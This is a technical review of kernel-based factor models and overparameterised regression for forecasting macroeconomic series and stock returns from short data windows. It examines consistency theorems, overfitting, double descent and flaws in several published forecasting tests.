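Blanchard and Krämer (2009), in *Kernel Partial Least Squares is Universally Consistent*, assume independent observations, a bounded target, a bounded kernel and a universal kernel. A kernel is universal if its functions can approximate any regression function with finite variance, as those of the RBF kernel can. If f is the true regression function and f̂ the estimate, then with probability one

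‖f̂ − f‖ → 0 as T → ∞

where ‖·‖ is the root mean squared difference over the distribution of the predictors. The theorem gives no rate.

Their proof begins with the case where the forecaster knows the true distribution. In that case, kernel PLS with m components is at least as close to f as the projection of f on the first m kernel principal components. This holds because kernel PLS chooses the best weights that a polynomial in the eigenvalues can produce. One of the available polynomials fits the first m directions exactly and does no worse on any other direction than dropping that direction would. This is a theoretical advantage of supervision, but it doesn't account for sampling error.

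The number of components must rise slowly with the sample size to control sampling error. Blanchard and Krämer give two rules for choosing it from the data. The first tracks an upper bound on the estimation error, which starts at 4√(ln T/T), and stops adding components when the bound becomes too large. At T = 120 the bound starts at 0.80 and the rule stops before it completes one component, so the forecast is the sample mean. Even in the most favourable case, the rule needs about 14,500 observations to keep one component. The second rule limits the product of the number of components and a squared measure of how unstable the underlying equations are.

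The theorem requires the number of components to grow without limit, so it does not cover a filter that always uses one. With a single component, more data removes the sampling error but not the error from having too few components.

Singer, Krivobokova and Munk (2017), in *Kernel partial least squares for stationary data*, allow the predictors to be correlated over time. Their explicit rates apply to normal predictors whose autocorrelation at lag j is at most (j + 1)^(−q). A larger q means that the dependence dies out faster. The rates also depend on two properties of the problem:

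- r measures how strongly the target favours high-variance directions. The value r = 1/2 means only that f belongs to the kernel's function space, and a larger r means a smoother function.
- s, between 0 and 1, measures how slowly the eigenvalues decline. It comes from the effective dimension Σμᵢ/(μᵢ + λ), where μᵢ are the eigenvalues of C. This is a sum of ridge weights, and it grows at most like λ^(−s) as the penalty λ goes to zero.

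With a suitable stopping rule, the error ‖f̂ − f‖ is then of order

T^(−r/(2r+s)) if q > 1, and T^(−qr/(2r+s)) if 0 < q < 1

With short memory (q > 1), the error falls at the same rate as for independent data. For an RBF kernel with one normal predictor, that rate is close to 1/√T, apart from a logarithmic factor. With long memory, the error falls only about as fast as T^(−q/2). If q = 1/4, halving the error takes roughly 256 times as much data, compared with four times under short memory.

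Singer and colleagues checked these rates in simulations with one predictor and 200 to 1,000 observations. With a first-order autoregression and a coefficient of 0.9, the error was somewhat higher than with independent data but fell at about the same rate. With q = 1/4, the error fell more slowly. They used the number of components that minimized the true error, which a forecaster could not know.

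An estimator can converge at the same rate on autocorrelated data as on independent data even when the autocorrelated sample contains much less information. For example, 120 monthly observations of a normal series with autocorrelation 0.9ʲ at lag j give about as precise an estimate of its variance as 13 independent observations.

The model of Singer and colleagues also differs from a typical economic forecast. It holds the number of predictors fixed as T grows and assumes that the errors are independent of one another and of the entire predictor series. But errors in forecasts of 12-month growth overlap, and a shock to employment this month affects many predictors next month. Their stopping rule contains constants that depend on the unknown regression function, so a forecaster cannot apply it directly.

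### Applying the theorems to a ten-year window

For a forecaster with ten years of data, the theorems are most useful as a list of conditions to check. If the gap after the last retained eigenvalue of K/T is small, the factors may change a lot between windows. With strong persistence, 120 months should count as far fewer observations. If several relevant factors have different variances, a single supervised component will leave out part of the signal even in a very long sample.

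The theorems cannot show that a kernel forecast is accurate at T = 120 or that it beats a linear one. In a rolling window T is fixed, so the estimates in 2020 are no closer to their limit than those in 1970. T grows in an expanding window, but the proofs then hold only if the relationship between the predictors and the target stays the same throughout.

The proofs also treat the kernel, including γ, as fixed. In practice the forecaster chooses γ from the same short window, often re-choosing it for each forecast, and each new value changes the population eigenvectors that the estimates are supposed to approach.

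## Overfitting and instability in short samples

A ten-year window of monthly data contains 120 outcomes, and an RBF kernel can supply 119 directions for fitting them. The risk of overfitting depends on how the forecaster chooses among these directions.

### Fitting noise exactly

Suppose the target is pure noise, independent from month to month and unrelated to the predictors. Kernel principal components fit only a little of this noise, because the forecaster builds them without using the target. Over T months, the demeaned target ỹ can vary in T − 1 directions, and noise spreads evenly over them on average. A regression on r components therefore explains an expected share r/(T − 1) of the target's sample variance. With six components and 120 months, that is 6/119, or 5%. The share is higher if the forecaster uses the target to choose r.

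A single supervised factor can fit all of the noise. With a very narrow RBF kernel, K is close to I − J, which leaves the demeaned target unchanged, so Kỹ ≈ ỹ. The regression then reproduces every outcome with a slope of one. BIC does not detect the overfitting, because the regression has only one coefficient and almost no residual error.

The kernel does not have to be that narrow. One supervised factor explains a share of the target equal to the squared correlation between Kỹ and ỹ:

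R² = (ỹ'Kỹ)² / (ỹ'ỹ · ỹ'K²ỹ)

The table gives rough values for a target that is pure noise in the one-factor panel used earlier, with 120 predictors and 120 independent months. The values come from the approximate eigenvalues of K, not from any published study.

| γ | Similarity at squared distance 240 | Noise fitted by one supervised factor | Noise fitted by one kernel principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
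| 1/240 | 0.37 | about 20% | 0.8% |
| 1/60 | 0.02 | more than 80% | 0.8% |
| Very large | 0 | 100% | 0.8% |

Even with γ = 1/240, a standard choice, the factor fits a fifth of the noise. The variation specific to each predictor makes every month more similar to itself than to any other month, so each outcome gets extra weight in its own fitted value.

With an extremely narrow kernel, a new month resembles no earlier one, so the forecast is the historical mean, which is fairly harmless. The in-sample fit is 100%, but the out-of-sample R² is about zero. A slightly wider kernel can forecast worse if it connects each month only to its neighbours in time, because the forecast then repeats the latest known outcomes, whether or not outcomes persist.

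Kernel principal components fail differently when the kernel is this narrow. The leading eigenvectors single out the few pairs of months that happen to be most alike, and each factor is nearly constant across all other months.

### Factors that change places

Components can also be unstable at a sensible width. Suppose that two directions have true eigenvalues λ₁ and λ₂, and that sampling error adds a covariance e between them. The estimated first component then leans towards the second direction by an angle θ, where

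tan 2θ = 2e/(λ₁ − λ₂)

If the target depends only on the first direction, the estimated component explains a share cos²θ of it. With e = 1 and an eigengap of 10, θ is 6° and the share is 99%. With an eigengap of 1, θ is 32° and the share falls to 72%. Kutateladze's eigenvector bound depends on the eigengap in the same way.

Components can also swap order. In the one-factor panel, a quadratic kernel with σ² = 61 gives the factor f and its square almost the same variance. If a crisis month with f four standard deviations below its mean enters the window, the sample variance of f rises by about an eighth and that of f² nearly doubles. The squared factor then becomes the first component, and it may fall back to second when the crisis month leaves the window ten years later. A forecaster who keeps one component would use f in some decades and f² in others. Keeping both solves this problem, but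 the last component kept can still swap with the first one dropped. Such swaps could explain some of the erratic results in published tests.

The supervised factor Kỹ has no such boundary. It involves no eigenvectors, so a small change in K or the target changes it only slightly. The same is true of kernel ridge regression with a fixed penalty.

Ordinary principal components have similar trouble when factors are weak. In *Benign Overfitting in Economic Forecasting via Noise Regularization*, Liao, Ma and colleagues (2023) point out that reliable factor estimation needs clearly separated eigenvalues. Their most extreme example forecasts annual US stock returns from 15 predictors and 20 years of data. A standard criterion always chose the maximum of ten factors, which left few observations per coefficient, and the out-of-sample R² was −173%.

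### Months unlike any before

When a new month is far from every month in the window, all its RBF similarities approach zero. The forecast from one supervised factor then approaches

ȳ − bΣₜ ḡₜỹₜ

where b is the regression slope and ḡₜ is the average similarity of month t to the window. Nothing in this expression depends on the new month, so an unprecedented boom and an unprecedented collapse get the same forecast. The constant is not always the historical mean, because outcomes from isolated months, with a low ḡₜ, pull it towards themselves. In the three-period example it is 0.82, while the mean is 0.67.

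A polynomial kernel has the opposite problem, because a curvature too small to detect within the sample can dominate the forecast outside it. Suppose the target depends on a factor f with a noise variance of one, and the forecaster estimates coefficients on f and f² from 120 independent months. The standard error of the coefficient on f² is about 0.065. This adds an error of 0.2 to the forecast at f = −2, but 6.4 at f = −10, where the error in the linear coefficient adds 0.9.

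The pandemic produced such a month when the US unemployment rate rose from 4.4% in March 2020 to 14.8% in April. If monthly changes normally have a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, the rise was 52 standard deviations and alone added about 2,700 to the squared distance from an ordinary month. With γ = 1/240, that reduces the similarity to about 0.00001. An RBF forecast made from April 2020 would have been nearly the same if unemployment had fallen by ten points instead.

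Including April 2020 in the standardisation inflates the standard deviation, so no reading in a 120-month window can be more than about 10.9 standard deviations from the mean. But the other 119 months then look almost identical on that series until April 2020 leaves the window.

Linear factors are more sensitive to extreme readings. Suppose that 60 of 120 predictors have an extreme reading in the same month and little variation otherwise. That month's diagonal entry in XX' is 60 × 119 = 7,140, and the sum of all the eigenvalues is 14,400. The largest eigenvalue is at least as large as any diagonal entry, so the first component accounts for about half of the variation and mostly reflects that month. A quadratic kernel makes this problem worse, but an RBF kernel avoids it because all the diagonal entries of its kernel matrix are equal.

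McCracken and Ng's outlier rule would treat the April jump in unemployment as missing. This would make the factors more stable, but the forecaster would lose the most important news in the panel.

### The error peak and the second descent

Research in machine learning has complicated this case for keeping models small. As a regression gains parameters, its out-of-sample error typically falls, rises to a peak where the model first fits every training observation exactly, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. Spiess, Imbens and Venugopal (2023), in *Double and Single Descent in Causal Inference*, found it when they predicted wages for workers outside a training sample of 3,000. They expanded eight variables into 8,408 and added them to the regression in random order. The error peaked at 3,000 variables, and the best of the very large models did only slightly better than a regression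 on the original eight.

Beyond the peak, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the data perfectly. The usual choice is the one with the smallest length,

β̂ = X'(XX')⁻¹ỹ

which is ridge regression in the limit as the penalty goes to zero. Researchers therefore call it ridgeless regression. Like ordinary ridge regression, it has a kernel version.

Carriero, Huber and Pettenuzzo (2026), in *Double Descent and Benign Overfitting in Macroeconomic Forecasting*, explain the peak with a formula. If the predictors are normal and N is below T − 1, estimation error adds σ²N/(T − N − 1) to the mean squared forecast error, where σ² is the noise variance. This grows without limit as N approaches T − 1. If N exceeds T + 1 and the predictors are independent with variance one, the corresponding figure is σ²T/(N − T − 1). More predictors then reduce the effect of noise, but the short coefficient vector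 also misses an expected share 1 − T/N of the signal. For T = 120, the formulas give:

| Predictors N | Error from noise, in units of σ² | Share of signal missed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.05 | 0% |
| 60 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 118 | 118 | 0% |
| 122 | 120 | 2% |
| 240 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 1,200 | 0.11 | 90% |

With 1,200 independent predictors, the forecast is close to the mean, so it contains little noise or signal. The second descent in this table is therefore not evidence of forecasting skill.

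Benign overfitting is the stronger property that a model that fits every observation exactly still attains the lowest possible forecast error as the sample grows. Carriero and colleagues use conditions that Peter Bartlett and co-authors proved in 2020. The signal must lie in a few directions with large variance, and many other directions must have small, similar variances. The regression can then spread the noise thinly over the low-variance directions and forecast from the high-variance ones. A panel with a few common factors has roughly this variance structure.

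The difficulty is the number of weak directions. Let λᵢ be the eigenvalues of the predictors' covariance matrix. Carriero and colleagues measure the effective number of directions beyond the first k as

R = (Σᵢ₍ᵢ>ₖ₎ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ₍ᵢ>ₖ₎ λᵢ²

which equals N − k if all the remaining eigenvalues are equal, and less if they are not. Benign overfitting requires T/R to be close to zero. In FRED-MD, with T = 798 and N = 122, they find no k for which R exceeds 18.2, so T/R is at least 44. Even perfectly equal eigenvalues could not bring it below 6.5. The quarterly panel does little better, with a lowest ratio of 39. Some of their quarterly values of R are below one, which is impossible for the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix, but the monthly values don't have this problem. Carriero and colleagues conclude that real panels are too small to reach the benign regime directly.

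### Synthetic predictors and the factor kernel

They still wanted to see the whole error curve, so they split the 798 months of FRED-MD into 399 for estimation and 399 for testing, and forecast inflation, real personal income, industrial production and unemployment. Each model contained one lag of the target, to which they added principal components one by one until all 122 were included.

That gives at most 123 coefficients, far short of the 399 needed to reach the peak. To go further, they appended synthetic copies of the panel. Each copy keeps the estimated common component of every series and replaces the series-specific variation with random noise of the same variance. Two copies bring the count to 367 and three to 489. For all four targets, the error rose sharply near 399 and then fell and levelled off.

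In the monthly data, the peak and the second descent come from simulated columns, so they are not evidence that forecasters would gain from collecting hundreds more real series. The quarterly panel has about 240 predictors and a training sample of 132 quarters, so the real series alone are enough to reach the threshold, and the error again peaks near it.

With infinitely many copies, the simulation turns into a kernel method. Take the inner product of two months within one synthetic copy. Its expected value is

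f̂ₜ'Λ̂'Λ̂f̂ₛ, plus tr(Ψ̂) if t = s

where f̂ₜ holds the estimated factors, Λ̂ the loadings, and tr(Ψ̂) is the sum of the specific variances of all the series. Because the noise is independent across months, it contributes only when a month meets itself. Averaged over many copies, the T by T matrix of inner products therefore approaches K + λI, with

Kₜₛ = f̂ₜ'Λ̂'Λ̂f̂ₛ and λ = tr(Ψ̂)

Ridgeless regression on the enlarged panel thus becomes kernel ridge regression with a kernel built from the factors, as Carriero and colleagues show in Proposition 1. They conclude that overfitting, when it works, does so because it implicitly builds a well-behaved kernel, not because extra parameters are desirable in themselves.

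For the forecasting test, they use the limit directly instead of synthetic data. The benchmark is a diffusion index forecast with one lag of the target and up to 20 factors. They estimate both models on rolling windows of 120 months and forecast every usable FRED-MD series. The factor kernel had a lower error than the benchmark for 92% of targets one month ahead and for 99% at 6 and 12 months. The average gain was small, with a root mean squared error about 1% lower at one month. The improvement was statistically significant for 34% of the targets where the kernel had a lower error at one month, and for 54% at six. With FRED-QD and windows of 40 quarters, the kernel had a lower error for 96% to 99% of targets, and the average gain was 5% one quarter ahead and about 3% at longer horizons.

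These gains come from shrinkage, not nonlinearity. The tested model uses the same kernel as Proposition 1. That kernel is linear in the factors, so the forecast is a weighted sum of the benchmark's factors and the lag. The model differs from the benchmark only in using a ridge penalty, which shrinks the coefficients on the factors and leaves the lag coefficient unpenalised. Carriero and colleagues attribute the gains to the pooling of economically similar months, but least squares on the same factors also weights past months by inner products.

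The amount of shrinkage is easy to calculate. If a factor accounts for a share s of the variation in a standardised panel, and all the factors together leave a share u unexplained, the ridge weight on that factor is sT/(sT + u). With u = 0.5:

| Factor's share of variation | Weight with 120 months | Weight with 40 quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 2% | 0.83 | 0.62 |

The penalty barely affects a strong factor in the monthly windows and has more effect in the quarterly ones, which is consistent with the larger quarterly gains. With a positive penalty and at most 20 factors, the tested model does not fit 40 outcomes exactly, although Carriero and colleagues present the quarterly results as evidence that models that fit the training data exactly can forecast well.

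Two details limit what can be concluded from the test. According to its general description, each estimation sample includes only outcomes known when the forecast is made, but the formulas for the factor kernel also include the outcome to be forecast. This is probably a slip in notation, but if the computation followed the formulas, the comparison would favour the kernel. The evaluation also includes 2020 but does not report results for that year separately. The average quarterly gain at the shortest horizon was 0.7% in 1969–1989, 1.2% in 1989–2009 and 6.7% in 2009–2025, and a few pandemic quarters could account for much of the last figure.

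### Adding noise on purpose

Liao and colleagues reach a similar result by adding q columns of random normal numbers to the panel. They run ridgeless regression on the expanded panel and keep only the coefficients on the real predictors. They repeat this 50 times with new random numbers and average the forecasts.

It works because the noise columns act as a penalty. If Z is the T by q matrix of noise, the coefficients on the real predictors are

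X'(XX' + ZZ')⁻¹y

and the expected value of ZZ' is qI. Adding q noise columns is therefore close to ridge regression with λ = q. The two are not identical, because Z is random, and Liao and colleagues argue that random shrinkage of the same average size causes less bias.

They also prove that dropping irrelevant predictors is not enough if the number of relevant ones grows in proportion to T. An unpenalised regression on exactly the relevant predictors then never becomes as accurate as a forecast from the true factors. FRED-MD fits this case well, with roughly 120 series and windows of 120 months. Extra lags of the target don't help either. For a series of length T, a ridgeless autoregression with p lags gives exactly the same forecast as one with T − p lags, because each added lag also removes an observation, so with 100 months, 90 lags give the same forecast as ten.

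The table shows their mean squared errors for two applications. The inflation forecasts are one month ahead and use 102 FRED-MD predictors and 120-month windows. The growth forecasts cover 45 countries at a time and use 60 country characteristics and a training sample of 45 other countries.

| Method | Change in US inflation | GDP growth across countries |
|---|---|---|
| Noise columns added | 0.982 | 0.940 |
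| Ridge regression | 1.102 | 1.193 |
| Lasso (selects predictors) | 1.103 | 1.262 |
| Principal components | 1.122 | 1.073 |

In real data, the advantage of adding noise columns over ridge regression is surprisingly large for such closely related methods. In Liao and colleagues' simulations, the errors were almost the same, for example 2.15 with noise columns and 2.17 with ridge. The larger gaps in real data may therefore come more from how they chose the amount of shrinkage than from the randomness of the noise. For inflation, they set the number of noise columns using an early part of the sample but tuned ridge by five-fold cross-validation.

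The inflation error also stays nearly flat as the total number of columns rises from 526 to more than 13,000. If the predictors have variance one, the ridge weight on a factor with 16% of the variation falls from about 0.8 at 526 columns to 0.13 at 13,000. Because such heavy shrinkage barely reduces accuracy, the predictors probably contain little usable information about next month's change in inflation.

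### The dispute over complex models of stock returns

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou make the strongest case for very large models in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2022; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2024). They forecast monthly US stock market returns with up to 12,000 features built from 15 standard predictors, and estimate the model on as few as 12 months of data.

Kelly and colleagues start from the fact that nobody knows the true form of the relationship between predictors and returns. Small models approximate it badly, and adding features improves the approximation but makes the model harder to estimate. They prove that once the features outnumber the observations, the better approximation outweighs the added difficulty of estimation, so expected accuracy rises with the number of features. Suitable shrinkage improves the forecasts further.

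In their test, an investor holds more stocks when the forecast is higher. From 1926 to 2020, this strategy's annual Sharpe ratio (the average return above the risk-free rate divided by its volatility) was about 0.47 higher than that of holding the market. The out-of-sample R² was clearly negative for most of the models. Kelly and colleagues argue that R² falls when forecasts are too large, even if their direction is right, and that an investor can profit from the direction. They also report that the strategy reduced its stock holdings before 14 of 15 recessions.

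Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, accepts that the strategy made money but disputes that the model learned anything from its 12 months of data. Each feature is the sine or cosine of a random weighted sum of the predictors. With enough of them, the inner product of two months' features approaches an RBF kernel, here with γ = 2. The regression with 12,000 features is therefore approximately a ridgeless kernel regression with a 12 by 12 Gram matrix G. Its forecast is

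r̂ = k*'G⁻¹r

where r holds the last 12 returns and k* the current month's similarities to the months in the window. Kelly and colleagues also rescale each feature within the window, which changes the kernel somewhat. Nagel approximates this with a simple adjustment, and the resulting forecasts have a correlation of 0.93 with the originals.

The forecast is thus a weighted sum of the last 12 returns, with weights that depend only on the predictors. Most predictors, such as the dividend–price ratio, change slowly, so the latest months are the most similar to the current one and get the most weight. With γ = 2, the similarity between two months is 0.74 if all 15 predictors differ by 0.1 and only 0.0006 if they differ by 0.5. In turbulent periods, the distances between months grow and all the weights shrink, so the forecast falls back to a constant close to zero, as the RBF kernel does in unfamiliar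 months. The strategy therefore buys after recent gains and holds less when the predictors are volatile, which could explain its smaller positions before recessions even if it cannot predict them.

Nagel tests this explanation with a simple strategy that gives linearly declining weights to the last 12 returns and divides them by the variance of the predictors. Its excess return over the market has a t-statistic of 3.7, compared with 2.4 for the complex strategy with 12,000 features. After he controls for the simple strategy, the complex strategy's excess return falls by about two thirds and is no longer significant.

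He then adds an artificial component to the data that makes returns tend to reverse. The complex model still predicts that they will continue, and the strategy loses money. A model that had learned from the window would have predicted reversals, or at least stopped predicting continuation. Finally, he scrambles the predictors in a way that removes most of their information about returns but keeps their persistence and changing volatility. The strategy performs nearly as well as before.

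Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, respond to this and other criticism, add new theory and evidence, and maintain that the challenges have "little bearing" on the original arguments or findings. Another critic found that accuracy no longer rises with the number of features if the forecaster averages forecasts over many random sets of features. According to Nagel, Kelly and Malamud answer that an average of many small models is itself a complex model. Spiess and colleagues give this view some support by showing that a ridgeless regression on many variables is a weighted average of regressions on fewer.

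The theorem assumes that the predictors are independent over time, so Nagel's evidence does not refute it. But the actual predictors are highly persistent, and his explanation depends on this persistence. The experiment with reversing returns is especially hard to reconcile with learning from 12 months of data, so the trading profits are weak evidence for the theorem's practical value.

Nagel finds the same behaviour with 60- and 120-month windows as with 12-month windows. In macroeconomics, this behaviour could be mistaken for forecasting skill, because inflation and employment are persistent and a narrow kernel that copies recent outcomes may easily beat the historical mean. A fair test compares the kernel forecast with a benchmark that includes lags of the target.

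## Forecasting tests of kernel factors on US and euro area data

Three studies and a bachelor's thesis have tested kernel factors on real macroeconomic data. All four report gains for some kernel method at some horizon, but they use different benchmarks, and the two most detailed studies seem to have conflicting results on kernel principal components.

### Nonlinear factors or a nonlinear forecasting equation

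Giovannelli tested nonlinear factors and a nonlinear forecasting equation separately. He forecast industrial production and consumer prices in the US and the euro area 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. Kernel principal components gave significantly better forecasts than linear factors. Replacing the linear forecasting equation with a neural network made no difference to accuracy. Any useful nonlinearity therefore seems to lie in the factors, not the forecasting equation.

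The neural network result agrees with part of Giovannelli's doctoral thesis, *Nonlinear Forecasting Using a Large Number of Predictors* (2010), which combined a neural network with linear factors to forecast eight US series. The network's forecasts were good for the period before 1984, when growth and inflation became much steadier, but after that they were only as accurate as the benchmark's.

Giovannelli's result for kernel factors is weaker than it looks because of how the kernel parameter was tuned. Hoxha (2019) writes in *Forecasting Inflation Using Many Predictors* that Giovannelli searched values from 1 to 1,000 and reported only the best-performing one, which a forecaster could not have known in advance. With so many candidates, some improvement is likely by chance, and an ordinary significance test doesn't correct for the search. Giovannelli's test is also the only one of the four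 that covers the euro area, so there is little evidence on kernel factors outside the US.

### Eight monthly US series from 1970 to 2020

Kutateladze tuned the kernel inside each estimation window, which makes his test much closer to real forecasting. He took one target from each of the eight groups in FRED-MD: real personal income, civilian employment, housing starts, real consumption, the M1 money stock, the federal funds rate, consumer prices and the S&P 500. He forecast each target 1, 3, 6, 9, 12, 18 and 24 months ahead, giving 56 combinations of target and horizon. The benchmark was a linear diffusion index forecast with lags of the target.

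The sigmoid kernel had the lowest error in 41 of the 56 combinations and the RBF kernel in 12. At one month, neither differed much from linear factors. At horizons of six months or more, the sigmoid kernel forecast better than linear factors for all eight targets. Its largest gain was for the federal funds rate at 24 months, where the MSPE ratio was 0.795, which means the typical error was about 11% smaller. Only these two kernels were often significantly better than the benchmark by the Diebold–Mariano test.

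The quadratic kernel did badly, with ratios between 1.07 and 4.00. Adding the squares of all predictors to the panel (SPC) beat linear factors only for the federal funds rate at one month. Adding squared factors to the forecasting equation (PC²) was slightly worse than linear factors at short horizons and far worse at long ones, with a ratio of 386 for employment at 24 months.

An earlier version of the test, Kutateladze (2020), shows how much these results depend on one setting. It used the same data, targets and horizons but allowed at most three factors, three lags of the factors and three lags of the target. The later version raised each limit to six. The table gives the average ratio over the eight targets, calculated from his results:

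| Horizon in months | Sigmoid, limit of six | Sigmoid, limit of three | RBF, limit of six | RBF, limit of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.001 | 0.996 |
| 3 | 0.976 | 0.981 | 0.993 | 0.991 |
| 6 | 0.933 | 0.958 | 0.975 | 0.971 |
| 9 | 0.912 | 0.959 | 0.947 | 0.970 |
| 12 | 0.910 | 0.975 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
| 18 | 0.886 | 0.939 | 0.932 | 0.955 |
| 24 | 0.895 | 0.914 | 0.957 | 0.963 |

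With a limit of three, both kernels still beat linear factors at the longer horizons. But from six months on, the sigmoid kernel's average gain is 5%, compared with 9% under the higher limit. For the federal funds rate at 24 months, the ratio is 0.863 instead of 0.795. Both versions report only ratios, so it is unclear whether the higher limit improved the kernel forecasts or made the linear benchmark worse by letting it overfit more.

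Neither version compares the forecasts with a plain autoregression or the historical mean. If the linear forecast's squared error at 24 months were 30% higher than that of the historical mean, a ratio of 0.795 would still leave the kernel forecast's squared error 3% higher. Kernel factors therefore beat linear ones in this setup, but they may not be useful for forecasting two years ahead.

The sigmoid kernel did best, which is also odd because with Kutateladze's offset it is poorly suited to U-shaped effects. Its advantage may come from the tanh function levelling off, which limits the influence of extreme months, but he does not test this. The forecasts run to April 2020, and he gives no results that exclude the start of the pandemic.

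### Why squared factors failed at long horizons

The ratio of 386 is probably due more to the number of coefficients than to the squared factors themselves. With K factors, m lags of each factor and p lags of the target, the linear forecasting equation has 1 + p + mK coefficients. If K, m and p can each be at most six, the equation has at most 1 + 6 + 36 = 43 coefficients. PC² adds a square for each factor at each lag, raising the maximum to 79.

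Kutateladze describes a window of 120 − h months, which is 96 months at h = 24. Not all of them can be used for estimation. If the window contains only data available at the forecast date, the last 24 months have no known outcome yet, and six lags use up another five months at the start. That leaves 120 − 2h − 5 observations:

| Horizon in months | Months in window | Usable observations | Maximum coefficients in PC² | Range of PC² ratios |
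|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 108 | 91 | 79 | 1.18 to 2.52 |
| 18 | 102 | 79 | 79 | 9.1 to 67.2 |
| 24 | 96 | 67 | 79 | 19.4 to 386.3 |

The errors become extremely large at 18 months, where the largest PC² model can first fit every observation exactly. BIC, which selects the model, favors such a fit. Its first term, T·ln(RSS/T), falls without limit as the residuals approach zero, so an exact fit scores better than any sensible model despite the penalty on its 79 coefficients. The linear equation avoids this problem because its 43 coefficients cannot fit 67 observations exactly.

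This calculation is not in the paper, but it helps settle an inconsistency there. Kutateladze writes that he extracts three factors, then allows up to six. With three factors and six lags, PC² would have at most 43 coefficients, too few to fit the data exactly at any horizon, so the explosion points to six factors. The sentence about three factors is probably left over from the 2020 version, where it also appears and where three was the limit. In that version, PC² had at most 22 coefficients, and its highest ratio was 2.62. At 24 months, its ratio for employment was 1.195, and it beat linear factors by 23% for housing starts.

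The pattern also supports Kutateladze's statement that he used only information available at the forecast date. If he had estimated on outcomes up to the month before the target, he would have had 91 usable observations at 24 months, the same number as at 12 months in the table, where nothing exploded.

### The kernel three-pass filter on quarterly data

Jat and Padha compared seven methods on FRED-QD: an autoregression with two lags, linear principal components, SPC, PC², kernel principal components, the linear three-pass filter and their own kernel version of that filter. After they dropped series with missing values, the data had 176 series covering 170 quarters, from late 1964 to early 2007. They used rolling windows of 119 quarters.

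The first tests used proxies suggested by economic theory. For GDP one quarter ahead, with consumption and investment as proxies, the out-of-sample R² was 0.768 for the kernel filter and 0.621 for the linear one. For inflation, with GDP and the money supply as proxies, both filters had an R² of 0.265.

In the main comparison, the target served as its own proxy. Jat and Padha forecast each of the 176 series at eight horizons between 1 and 12 quarters, which gives 1,408 combinations, and counted how often each method had the highest R². The table shows these shares at four of the horizons:

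| Horizon in quarters | Autoregression | Linear filter | Kernel filter | Kernel principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 0.6% | 5.1% | 0% |
| 4 | 64.8% | 2.3% | 30.1% | 1.1% |
| 8 | 9.1% | 9.7% | 69.9% | 7.4% |
| 12 | 4.0% | 13.1% | 76.1% | 2.3% |

At horizons of one to four quarters, the autoregression was best in 84% of cases and the kernel filter in 13%. At horizons of six quarters or more, the kernel filter was best in 66% of cases and the autoregression in 12%. With the autoregression excluded from the comparison, the kernel filter was best in 76% of all comparisons.

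Jat and Padha describe their method as competitive even at short horizons, because it is often close to the best. They count a method as joint best if its R² is within a given percentage of the highest. With a tolerance of 20%, the kernel filter's share of best results at short horizons rises from 13% to 49%. This is a very lenient standard when R² is high. If the best method has an R² of 0.95, one with 0.76 also qualifies, although its squared error is almost five times as large.

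The long-horizon results are remarkable, and the R² values for individual series make them more so:

| Target and method | 1 quarter | 4 quarters | 8 quarters | 12 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, autoregression | 0.929 | 0.719 | −0.216 | −0.724 |
| GDP, linear filter | 0.667 | 0.493 | 0.193 | 0.201 |
| GDP, kernel filter | 0.808 | 0.701 | 0.544 | 0.434 |
| S&P 500, autoregression | 0.953 | 0.866 | 0.456 | 0.272 |
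| S&P 500, linear filter | 0.706 | 0.566 | 0.458 | 0.523 |
| S&P 500, kernel filter | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.586 | 0.781 |

Stock prices are hard to forecast, yet the kernel filter apparently explains 78% of their variation three years ahead, nearly as much as one quarter ahead. Two features of the test could produce this result even if the filter has little ability to forecast stock prices.

### Persistent targets and the timing of outcomes

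The first is the data transformation. Most studies use growth rates or changes from one period to the next. Jat and Padha instead use a method by James Hamilton and Jin Xi, which in its standard form replaces each series with the part that its values from two years earlier do not predict. For a series that follows a random walk, this is roughly its change over two years. Two consecutive quarterly values then share seven of their eight quarterly changes, so their correlation is 0.875, and last quarter's value alone explains 77% of the variation in this quarter's.

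This persistence helps explain why the autoregression does well at short horizons, although its R² of 0.95 for the S&P 500 is higher than overlap alone would give. The overlap ends at eight quarters, the same horizon at which the autoregression's R² for GDP turns negative.

The factor methods do poorly at short horizons because their forecasting equations apparently contain no lags of the target. For exports one quarter ahead, the autoregression has an R² of 0.928, compared with 0.353 for linear principal components. A regression on factors and two lags would be unlikely to do so much worse than a regression on the lags alone. The kernel filter has an R² of 0.724, but part of that may also reflect persistence, since kernel forecasts tend to resemble recent outcomes.

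The second feature is more serious, because the training data include outcomes from up to h − 1 quarters after the date of the forecast. In the rolling-window procedure described in Jat and Padha's appendix, a window of w quarters starting in quarter j pairs the predictors of quarters j to j + w − 1 with the outcomes of quarters j + h to j + w + h − 1. The procedure then uses the predictors of quarter j + w to forecast the outcome in quarter j + w + h.

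This is harmless at a horizon of one quarter. But at 12 quarters, the forecast made in the third quarter of 1994 for the third quarter of 1997 would use the outcome from the second quarter of 1997, which is almost the same as the one to be forecast because of the transformation. A kernel method can easily exploit this because it usually gives the last outcome in the training data a large weight.

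The results suggest that the code followed the printed procedure, though it may not have. Genuine forecasts usually get worse as the horizon lengthens, as the autoregression's do here. The printed timing makes a nearly identical outcome available at every horizon beyond the first, which would explain why the kernel filter's accuracy for consumption, exports and the S&P 500 hardly declines over long ranges of horizons. Total housing starts also fit this explanation. The autoregression's R² for them is only 0.05 one quarter ahead, so copying a neighbouring outcome would not help much, and the kernel filter's R² is just 0.07 at 12 quarters.

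The results for one quarter ahead are not affected. At that horizon, the kernel filter beats the linear filter for all 15 distinct series that Jat and Padha report in detail, which is good evidence that the kernel improves a filter without lags. However, the autoregression beats the kernel filter for 13 of the 15. It is an open question whether the kernel would still help in a regression that includes lags of the target.

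### Other weaknesses of the quarterly test

Jat and Padha report detailed results for 16 series, but those for investment and industrial production are identical. All 56 numbers, covering seven methods at eight horizons, agree to three decimal places. Two different series could not produce this by chance, so one set of results must be in the wrong place. Readers cannot tell from the paper which one.

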